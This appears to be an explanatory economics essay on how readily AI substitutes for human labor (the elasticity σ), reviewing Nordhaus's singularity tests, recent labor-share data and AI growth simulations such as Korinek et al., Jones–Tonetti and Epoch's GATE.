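Suppose a developer spends 40 percent of her time writing code and 60 percent reviewing and releasing it, and each release needs fixed amounts of both, so σ between the two stages is zero. If AI starts to write all the code instantly, releases do not rise until she changes her schedule. Once she spends all her time on reviewing and releasing, releases rise by two-thirds. The gap between code and releases would shrink over time without any change in σ.

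Demirer and colleagues' formula holds human effort fixed at every stage, so it describes the developer before she changes her schedule. In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer attributed the gap partly to the limits of workflows from before AI, and said that companies could move people to the later stages or retrain them.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains grow mainly because models improve or because developers gain experience. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The effect on commits leveled off after a few months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models matter more than practice. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that developers gained more as they accumulated experience with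 AI, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. But the company they studied had few non-users left by then, only 36 after the last release, so their test could easily have missed an effect.

If the gains come from practice and reorganization, today's estimates of σ are short-run values, and the long-run σ for the same technology is probably higher. If they come from better models, the technology is changing, so even a perfect long-run estimate for today's AI would soon be out of date.

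### Replacing a worker and replacing labor

He and colleagues studied a company that, by April 2026, labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. AI had become a very close substitute for people in writing code, but the company still employed engineers to decide what to build, supervise the AI and approve the results. σ can therefore be very high for one task and low for the job that includes it.

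The difference is even larger for a whole economy. Suppose software development earns 2 percent of national income and σ between software and everything else is 0.5. Even if AI made software free and unlimited, the ceiling formula implies output would rise by only about 2 percent. If AI could do work that earns half of national income, output could double at the same σ. Output therefore depends more on how many kinds of work AI can do than on how completely it replaces people in any one of them.

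In 2015, Nordhaus illustrated the range of work AI would have to cover with tasks such as nursing, telling bedtime stories and changing flat tires. Language models can now make up a bedtime story in seconds. Nursing and changing a tire also take physical skill, so progress in language models is weak evidence about whether AI can do them. Similarly, AI helps scientists more with reading, writing and analysis than with work at the laboratory bench.

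### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Most models of AI and growth still use values of σ from before modern AI. The research group Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it cited Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing as a guide, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Tadepalli uses a task elasticity of 0.61 and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, and Tadepalli notes that these figures draw on aggregate estimates for capital and labor. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, found no direct estimates for AI and labor in Latin America and tried values from 0.8 to 1.6. Yango calls a σ high enough for AI to lower wages "empirically implausible", but there is too little evidence on AI to rule it out.

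The main argument against using past estimates is that AI keeps expanding the set of tasks that machines can do. Tadepalli tries to measure how fast, using AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50 percent success rate. On a set of software and research tasks, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with an estimate of how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

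At that rate, five doublings would take less than two years and leave people with about 1 percent of the research work they do today. But this result depends heavily on how widely tasks are spread. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for the spread, about 16 percent would remain after five doublings. The estimate of the spread comes from only 96 tasks, all with a clear goal and a measurable completion time. Also, an AI that fails half the time has not replaced anyone, unless checking its work is much cheaper than doing it.

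Studies of AI have so far found much the same bottlenecks as studies of older technology. Demirer and colleagues' σ of 0.25 is close to the 0.28 that Lashkari and colleagues found for computers and software in French firms. The two estimates relate different inputs, but both measure how people and machines work together while methods stay the same. Neither includes the effect of machines taking over the stage that was holding up the rest, as AI reviewers did in the company He and colleagues studied.

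Past estimates suggest that whatever work AI cannot do will severely limit output, because different kinds of work have usually been gross complements. But the estimates are almost no help in predicting how much work that will be. AI already replaces people more readily than earlier computers did in writing code, and probably in other tasks done on a screen. Whether it does so for labor as a whole depends on how readily it can replace people in reviewing, testing and physical work, where there is still little evidence.

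## What spending shares and prices reveal

Spending data cover the whole economy, while studies of AI itself cover a handful of companies and occupations. By the share rule, information inputs that are gross substitutes for everything else must take a rising share of spending as they get cheaper. Nordhaus looked for this rise in US data and found it in some of the data, but at a pace that would take about a century or more to transform the economy.

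### Consumer spending since 1929

To test whether spending grew faster where relative prices fell, Nordhaus used official figures for up to 90 categories of consumer spending and regressed each category's spending growth on the change in its relative price. By the share rule, the slope is 1 − σ, so a positive slope means σ is below one. The last two columns show the values of σ implied by his results.

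| Period | Observations | Slope | Implied σ | 95 percent range for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 48 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 to 1.20 |
| 1948–1969 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.58 to 0.78 |
| 1969–1990 | 83 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.62 to 1.26 |
| 1990–2013 | 90 | −0.17 | 1.17 | 0.96 to 1.38 |
| All four periods pooled | 246 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| 1929–2012 as one period | 48 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.98 |

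Nordhaus concluded that demand is inelastic on the whole, so shifts in spending slow growth slightly. For a group of well-measured categories, he put the loss at about 0.1 percentage points of consumption growth a year, or 0.015 points excluding gasoline.

This is weak evidence about computers. The lowest long-run value, 0.56, comes from the 48 categories with figures going back to 1929, before consumers could buy computers or internet access. The only value above one comes from 1990–2013, the period with the most information goods, and its range includes one. Every category also counts equally, so computers are just one of 90 data points.

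The regression also assumes that categories with rising prices are not the ones people favor as they get richer. Health care may violate this assumption. If people spend more on it because they are richer, and its price happens to rise at the same time, the effect of income will look like a low σ in the regression.

### Six information categories

Nordhaus also listed six categories of information goods and services. For a small category, the share rule gives

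σ = 1 + (growth of its share) / (rate at which its relative price falls).

The table applies this to his averages for 1990–2012. He labels two of the rows "Telecommunications", and his text suggests that one of them covers telephones.

| Category | Relative price, change per year | Share of spending, change per year | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information equipment | −21.1% | 4.7% | 1.22 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.84 |
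| Telecommunications (first row) | −2.9% | −1.3% | 0.55 |
| Telecommunications (second row) | −6.3% | 3.3% | 1.52 |
| Internet | −5.4% | 24.7% | 5.6 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

The σ of −0.9 for photographic equipment is impossible, since it would mean that people bought fewer cameras because cameras got cheaper. More likely, they started taking pictures with their phones, and their spending on phones counted in another category. The internet figure is too high, because millions of households were getting connected for the first time and would have done so even at a constant price.

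Both cases call for another term in the share rule:

growth of share = (σ − 1)h + z,

where h is the rate at which the relative price falls and z is the change in demand that has nothing to do with price. If the true σ for photographic equipment was 0.84, as for video equipment, falling prices reduced its share by only about 0.5 percent a year. The other 5.6 points were z.

Ignoring z throws off the estimate of σ by z/h, so the method works best where prices fall fastest. One percentage point of z shifts the estimate by 0.31 for photographic equipment but by only 0.05 for information equipment. Errors in the price data have a modest effect. If the true price of information equipment fell 30 percent a year, the estimate would drop from 1.22 to 1.16, still above one.

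Even so, the estimate of 1.22 is uncertain. The true σ would be one if new uses had raised demand for information equipment by 4.7 percent a year, or nearly threefold over 22 years. That is quite possible, since home computers went from a hobby to a household necessity in that period. Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand in the six categories. A line fitted through them gives a σ of about 1.06, or 1.38 excluding the internet.

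### Information capital in the capital stock

A high σ among consumers cannot make growth explosive in Nordhaus's model, so his figures for production matter more. They measure information capital's share of the value of all private capital, including housing.

| Share of US private capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
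| Equipment and software together | 1.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| All three | 3.3% | 8.0% | 8.9% |

Nordhaus counted this test as positive because information capital had become a larger part of the total. But nearly all of the growth in the share of equipment and software came before 1990. Over the next 22 years, both became much cheaper relative to other capital, and their combined share hardly changed. The share rule therefore implies a σ close to one.

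His tables also allow separate estimates for information processing equipment and software. Between 1990 and 2012, the quantity of equipment grew about 3.2-fold relative to all private capital, while its share of the total value fell by almost a fifth. Its relative price must therefore have fallen by about 74 percent, which gives a σ of 0.86. The same calculation gives 1.8 for equipment from 1960 to 1990 and about 2 for software from 1990 to 2012.

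New uses could explain much of this pattern. Offices bought their first computers in the earlier period, but in the later period they mostly replaced old ones, while software was still spreading to new tasks. These values also measure substitution only between information capital and other capital, whereas Nordhaus's conventional input also includes labor.

To estimate how far away the singularity might be, Nordhaus projected information capital's share forward at its 1960–2012 growth rate. The share would take more than a century to reach 80 percent, the level at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year in his simulation. With all three kinds of capital in the table, it would take about 115 years. The share rule gives a longer estimate, about 180 years, because a share must grow more slowly as it nears 100 percent.

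Nordhaus applied the 80 percent threshold to information capital's share of the capital stock, but the threshold refers to a share of income. The difference matters little, because information capital's share of income is also around 5 percent. Its share of yearly capital costs is larger than its share of the stock, but capital as a whole receives only 30 to 40 percent of income, and these two effects roughly cancel out.

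### Capital's share of income

Nordhaus's other positive result was a rise in the share of national income that does not go to workers. The share had grown by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by almost half a point a year since 2000. At the faster rate, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used to measure the trend. He called the projection primitive and wrote that nobody understood the reasons for the rise well enough to link it to information capital.

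His price data give a further reason for doubt. From 2000 to 2012, capital goods became only about 0.5 percent cheaper each year relative to wages. Meanwhile, the ratio of capital income to labor income grew by about 2 percent a year. If substitution toward cheaper capital were the only cause, σ would have to be

1 + 2/0.5 = 5,

which is far above almost every estimate of the aggregate elasticity. Between 1960 and 1990, capital goods became cheaper almost three times as fast, yet capital's share barely rose. Lower interest rates may have reduced the cost of using capital after 2000 by more than the prices of capital goods suggest. Otherwise, something besides cheaper capital must explain most of the rise.

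In his remaining tests, Nordhaus looked for faster growth in productivity and wages, faster falls in capital prices and a rapidly rising capital–output ratio. All of these tests were negative, but none of them identifies σ. Including the consumer test, five of the seven tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows a similar set of indicators every month. As of July 2026, it reported "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. These two indicators closely match the two positive tests in Nordhaus's paper.

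An indicator counts as strong evidence if its latest value is higher than at least 95 percent of simulated values. To produce these, the researchers estimate the indicator's level in 2010 from its trend up to 2019, then simulate random fluctuations around that level. A share that has kept rising at its old pace since 2010 can therefore qualify, so neither strong rating shows an acceleration. The researchers' notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical trends.

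They dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital is a gross substitute for labor because it is too hard to keep estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) timely and consistent.

Information capital remains a small part of the capital stock. In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2025), buildings and other structures made up 80 percent of all fixed assets in mid-2025. Equipment and intellectual property together, including trucks and machine tools, made up just under 20 percent, up from about 19 percent at the end of 2022. The share is larger within business capital alone, where intellectual property made up 15.1 percent in 2024, according to a dashboard of official data by Poleg.

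Intellectual property also received 40.5 percent of new business investment, but its share of the capital stock need not rise to that level. Suppose intellectual property loses 25 percent of its value each year, other business capital loses 5 percent, and both stocks grow by 3 percent a year. At 40.5 percent of investment, intellectual property would settle at about 16 percent of the stock, close to its current share, because most of the investment in it replaces software and research that have gone out of date.

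Spending on information processing equipment and software rose 16 percent, from $1.19 trillion in 2024 to $1.38 trillion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. The matching series in constant dollars, *Real gross private domestic investment*, also rose 16 percent, so prices were flat. For computers alone, spending rose 51 percent and real quantity rose 49 percent, which means that computers got slightly more expensive.

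Companies were therefore buying more because they wanted more computing for AI, not because official prices had fallen. The share rule gives meaningless results for such years. Using consumer prices as a rough guide to other prices, it gives equipment and software a σ of about −0.2 in 2023 and more than 4 in 2025. If the official statistics miss much of the improvement in AI chips, true prices did fall, but nobody can calculate σ without knowing how much they fell.

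### Labor's share since 2000

Labor's share has continued to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures it for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and 53.8 percent at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The BLS initially reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter but later revised its data.

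Another measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing GDP. It fell from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6 percent. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) describes 2026 as on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, but the official figure for 1929 is 49.5 percent, so 2026 would be the first such year since then.

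Labor's share of nonfarm business output has fallen by about 0.41 percentage points a year since early 2000. Repeating Nordhaus's extrapolation at that rate, the non-labor share would reach 80 percent in about 2107, well within the range he gave in 2015. The share going to employee pay would fall to 20 percent much sooner, in about 25 years, if it kept falling as fast as it did between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. But a single quarter is a poor basis for such a forecast, since profits can swing sharply within a year.

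### Other explanations for the fall

A falling labor share is evidence of a high σ only if nothing else caused it. Economists have proposed several other causes, and the recent data help us judge some of them.

Rognlie found that housing accounted for the long-term rise in capital's share of net income. But housing cannot be the main reason for the recent decline in labor's share, because the BLS measure excludes owner-occupied homes and has still fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000.

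**Accounting.** Counting software as investment lowers labor's measured share, and the effect grows as firms spend more on it. Between 2021 and 2025, yearly investment in information equipment and software rose by about $406 billion, or 1.2 percent of today's GDP of roughly $33 trillion. Even if the whole increase had been software, it would have lowered labor's share by only about 0.6 percentage points, while employees' share of income fell by 2.1 points over the same years. Based on Jerbashian's data up to 2019, accounting may explain more of the earlier decline.

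**Market power.** Higher markups raise the share of income going to profits even if σ and the price of capital don't change. Corporate profits were at a record share of income in the third quarter of 2026, which fits this explanation. In Nordhaus's data, capital's share of income rose from 2000 to 2012 while the capital–output ratio fell by about 0.2 percent a year. This also fits, because substituting cheaper capital for labor should have raised the ratio.

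This pattern does not prove market power, because automation could produce a similar one if much of the new capital is know-how that statisticians do not count. The two explanations also overlap, since cheaper IT helps large firms grow, as Lashkari and colleagues found in France.

Some of the latest fall in labor's share of income could reverse with the business cycle, because output often recovers before hiring and pay do. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, but real hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent and hours worked barely changed. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, says employers are getting more from their existing workers instead of hiring, and warns that such gains may run out. But EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the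 decline to 2001. The business cycle cannot explain a decline that long, which also began two decades before the current generation of AI.

Jerbashian attributes most of the decline in labor's share to information capital. In his US data, the share fell from 66.0 percent in 1998 to 61.4 percent in 2019. Using his estimated production function, he calculated that about 80 percent of this fall would not have happened if information and intellectual-property capital had neither grown nor improved.

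The 80 percent figure depends on his doubtful estimate of how fast information technology improved. Without that improvement, labor's share in his model would have fallen by only 0.3 points.

The timing and the price data both suggest that substitution toward cheaper information capital is at most part of the explanation. Market power and automation are at least as plausible, and neither requires σ to be above one.

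### Whether shares move early enough to give warning

Nordhaus wrote that the decline of labor would "flash sufficient warning signals" well in advance, giving people time to prepare. In an online discussion of his paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that his tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and depend on an opinionated model.

The model's constant σ makes shares change smoothly, but in the task models capital's share can stay flat for decades and then jump once machines can do every task.

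Even with a constant σ, how much warning people get depends on how fast the spending ratio grows. Suppose information capital's share of income starts at 5 percent, and people notice the change when it reaches 10 percent.

| Yearly growth of the ratio of information income to other income | Years from 5% to 10% | Years from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 143 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 36 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 12 |
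| 100% | 0.7 | 3.6 |

At the slow rates Nordhaus had in mind, governments would have generations to respond. At the fastest rate, they would have less than four years, and they would lose part of that time waiting for official statistics. Capital stock figures appear after a long delay, and statisticians revise income data for years after first publishing them.

Explosive growth of the kind Nordhaus modeled requires an enormous amount of new capital, which firms have to pay for before it can produce anything. Investment should therefore rise before the capital stock, and both should rise before output. Investment gives an earlier signal than income shares, but also more false alarms, because firms may invest heavily in a technology that turns out to be less useful than they expected.

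This reply is weaker if better software suddenly lets existing computers do much more work. The computers would already be in the capital stock, so neither investment nor information capital's share of the stock would have to rise first.

Stanford's researchers track direct economic effects rather than more speculative early signs, but some of their indicators could still move early. Real interest rates should rise as soon as investors expect much faster growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. The researchers also calculate how much of each dollar spent on an industry's products ultimately goes to owners of capital, including at its suppliers. If that share neared 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making machines with almost no labor, which could happen long before the national labor share collapsed. As of July 2026, interest rates were somewhat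 elevated, and the capital share for electronics was flat or slightly falling.

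## What simulations assume about substitution, and what growth they produce

Projections of growth with AI come from simulations, each of which assumes a value for some elasticity of substitution. Nordhaus set σ between information capital and everything else at 1.25. The main recent simulations use task models with a task elasticity between 0.3 and 0.61, so tasks are gross complements in all of them. Their results still range from 2.4 percent growth a year to infinite output by about 2060. In this section, σ means the task elasticity unless the text names another pair of inputs.

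### Where a task elasticity of 0.5 comes from

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, and σ across tasks is 0.5.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo assumed the same value in 2022. That value comes from a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum, who compared three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates are above one, and cite work on occupations by Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel.

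The elasticity of substitution between occupations is a doubtful proxy for the elasticity between tasks. A hospital can employ more nurses and fewer doctors, but it still has to diagnose patients, so estimates for occupations may overstate the elasticity between tasks. Estimates that use only three broad groups of occupations may be too low, because the closest substitutes for a job are usually in the same group.

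The model also applies the elasticity of 0.5 within a single kind of task. It treats contract review by AI and by lawyers as gross complements, although most clients would probably regard them as close substitutes. Each scenario assumes what share of contracts AI reviews, so cheap AI cannot replace lawyers' work faster than the scenario allows.

### How growth reaches 15 percent with σ below one

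Korinek and colleagues simulate three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The table weights workers' tasks by what people earned for doing them before AI.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
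| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI's work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, where AI creates no new tasks for people, the gain in the logarithm of output is roughly

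u·a + ψu − (1 − σ)·ψua − σ·(0.4/0.6)·R.

Here u is the share of tasks done with AI (0.30), a is the logarithm of the productivity gain (0.80), and ψ is the automated part of AI's work (0.90). The fraction 0.4/0.6 is capital's initial income divided by labor's, and R is the rise in the rental price of capital, about 0.17 in logarithms. Each term has a simple meaning:

- Cheaper work adds 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.
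- Machines take over 27 percent of workers' tasks. Firms install new capital to do them, and the workers move to other tasks, which adds 0.27.
- The tasks that still need people become a bottleneck because σ is below one. This subtracts 0.11.
- The rush to install machines makes capital more expensive, which subtracts 0.06.

The sum is about 0.34, and the model's exact equations give 0.36, or 43 percent more output. Korinek and colleagues report only 32 percent because displaced workers need time to find new jobs. Almost 12 percent of the labor force is unemployed at the start of 2030 in this scenario.

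Only the last two terms contain σ, and both are small, so the choice of 0.5 has little effect on the result. The next table shows solutions to the exact equations for the extreme scenario with other values of σ, assuming workers change jobs immediately.

| σ | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with an economy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | +42% |
| 0.5 | 30% | +43% |
| 0.8 | 30% | +47% |
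| 1.25 | 30% | +54% |
| 0.5 | 15% | +19% |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 1.25 adds 12 percentage points to GDP, while halving the share of tasks done with AI subtracts 24. The supply of capital also matters more than σ. When Korinek and colleagues varied how readily savers supply capital, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranged from 21 to 43 percent, even when workers changed jobs slowly.

Growth is fast because AI takes over many new tasks in a short time. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks done with AI is 1.4 percent in mid-2026, 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent a year later and 30 percent at the start of 2030. During 2029, the share rises by 13 percentage points, and output grows 13 percentage points faster than it would without AI.

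That pace cannot last. The scenarios end in 2030, but the assumed adoption curve, if extended, would add 12 points during 2030, 9 during 2031 and 5 during 2032. AI can never do more than 62 percent of workers' tasks in this model, because Korinek and colleagues leave out robots that could do physical work. Even if AI did all of those tasks at no cost and capital were plentiful, output would level off at about seven times what it would be without AI. An extra 13 points of growth a year would reach that limit in about 15 years.

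Research adds little to growth in this model. Higher output pays for more research, but the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Better ideas also do not lead to more tasks being automated. Korinek and colleagues therefore write that the model "cannot generate the singularities" of models with full research feedback.

This omission matters most for the extreme scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model assumes a rise in productivity from such self-improvement but does not simulate the process itself. More than one outside reviewer told Anthropic that the model may understate how much AI could speed up technology. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

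In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls by 15 percentage points in less than four years, although the elasticity of substitution (σ) is only 0.5. A fall that fast would therefore not prove that an elasticity is above one.

### A lower value, from capital and labor

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3. Charles Jones is also an author of the paper that sets it at 0.5, so one economist can consider both values reasonable.

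Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of substitution between all capital and all labor. When wages rise, firms can make more use of tasks that machines already do, and they can automate new tasks. A measured capital–labor elasticity includes both responses, while σ covers only the first, so the measured value is an upper limit on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues' corrected average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7, and Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5.

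The argument is sound if those studies gave firms enough time to automate. But an upper limit of 0.5 or 0.7 does not imply that σ is 0.3, and the lowest cited value depends on Gechert and colleagues' contested choice of which methods are best.

Jones and Tonetti also offer new evidence on information capital. The share of US business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent over roughly the next two decades. During that decline, information technology's income fell by about 1.6 percent a year relative to the income of other inputs. If computing became 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else, the share rule implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.84 between information technology and other inputs.

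New uses for computers should have raised their share of income, so the true elasticity may be even lower. This is some of the best evidence against an elasticity above one for Nordhaus's pair of inputs. But it does not cover the recent surge in AI spending, and the rising share before 2000 suggests the opposite.

With σ at 0.3, even perfect automation of a large part of the economy adds little to output at first. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI provides free, unlimited cognitive work of a kind that earns a third of GDP. Output rises by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and by about 240 percent if it is 0.75.

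These figures assume that the displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they made up half of all labor and were equally productive in the remaining tasks, output would rise by 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5.

### Why the explosion is slow

Jones and Tonetti's full simulation includes the research feedback that Korinek and colleagues left out. In the simulation, new ideas also let machines take over more tasks in both research and production.

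To measure past automation, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. Machines did about a third of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of about 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by humans.

Jones and Tonetti infer from these figures that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. Varying σ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves it only between 2.2 and 6.2 points. The result therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation, which is based on an AI tool's estimates of what machines could do decades ago.

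In one version of the simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

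The difference between the two versions depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ (phi), which is approximately

Φ ≈ [q + x/(1 − σ)]/g.

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, q is how much people improve at their own tasks each year (0.5 percent), and g is the initial growth rate of total output (3 percent). The formula applies when people always have some work left but their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Growth then settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one and explodes if Φ is above one.

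| σ | Φ if 1.7% of human tasks are automated a year | Φ if 4% are automated a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

If automation continues at its historical pace, the formula implies that growth becomes explosive when σ exceeds about 0.32, barely above the value that Jones and Tonetti chose. With the σ of 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' model, growth would be explosive, although this might not become visible for a century or more. If automation moves at the pace of the computer industry, growth is explosive at any value of σ.

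Their more exact calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for the historical pace. Growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year but would still be only 2.5 percent in 2075.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last human tasks. In one case machines eventually do everything, in another people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and in a third the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. At the historical pace of automation, income follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from the next few decades to tell which case applies. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to about half a percent in the second.

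In a 2024 paper, Korinek and Donghyun Suh had already examined the same split between full and partial automation. They rank tasks by complexity, and machines take over harder ones as technology advances. If there is a hardest task, machines can eventually do it, labor no longer limits output, and wages collapse. If there are always harder tasks and machines advance slowly enough, wages can rise forever. Their baseline scenario for human-level AI reaches full automation within 20 years.

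### Growth from adding AI workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, produces the fastest growth before full automation. Its default σ is about 0.61. Epoch AI took Knoblach and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labor, converted both ends into the CES exponent ρ, and picked a value near the middle. Jones and Tonetti would treat such an estimate as an upper limit on σ between tasks. The model does not accept a σ above about 0.83, so it cannot simulate tasks that are gross substitutes.

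AI systems in the model are "digital workers", and their number depends on computing power and the efficiency of software. Output combines workers' tasks with ordinary capital, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing, and research on chips and software. General technology stays constant, so growth in output per person comes almost entirely from adding AI workers and capital.

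In the default simulation of *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

This fast growth is again transitional, and it continues only because AI keeps taking over more tasks. If AI did 30 percent of workers' tasks and no more, unlimited AI workers would raise output to about 2.5 times its initial level at σ = 0.61, once ordinary capital had caught up. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling would be about 1.7 times. Growing at 20 percent a year, output would reach the higher ceiling in about five years and the lower one in about three.

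The planner also invests more in AI than any real economy has. The best policy in the simulation was to spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned for their Stargate data centers. In the default simulation, the world economy therefore grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

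Further simulations added three obstacles by assuming that investors underestimate the benefits of research, that nobody knows whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers never find other work. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation. These results are good evidence that bottlenecks between tasks do not rule out very fast growth. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the simulations leave out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots physical work would require.

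### The case against double-digit growth

Several leaders of AI companies expect double-digit growth soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

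They first ask readers to think about levels of income instead of growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it applies only to forecasts of sustained growth, because one year at 15 percent raises income by only 15 percent.

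Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows such rates. They argue that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
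- AI automates research and sets off explosive progress in technology.

The condition on spending is the substitution question in another form, since it fails if automated work and everything else are gross complements.

The strongest reply is that a burst of growth does not need all five. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Their equations also imply that spending on the automated tasks falls from 16 to 12 percent of GDP if workers change jobs immediately. Output still grows by 15 percent because automation keeps spreading to more tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who wrote more than a year before Moll and Imas, also argued that people can build AI workers far faster than a population can grow. They found it hard to stop their simulated economy from accelerating, even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

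The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly AI will take over work. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios, each percentage point of workers' tasks that moves to AI in the final year comes with 0.7 to 1 percentage point of extra growth. At that ratio, growth of 10 percent would require about 8 to 11 percentage points of workers' tasks to move to AI each year. They estimate that AI did about 1.4 percent of workers' tasks in mid-2026, so its share would have to rise about twentyfold by 2030 to reach the extreme scenario.

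Moll and Imas have good reason to doubt such a pace over the next few years. Calling it "extremely unlikely" for the whole period to 2041 is harder to justify, because a single fast wave of automation in the 2030s could be enough to produce it. Potlogea and Ho object to high confidence either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

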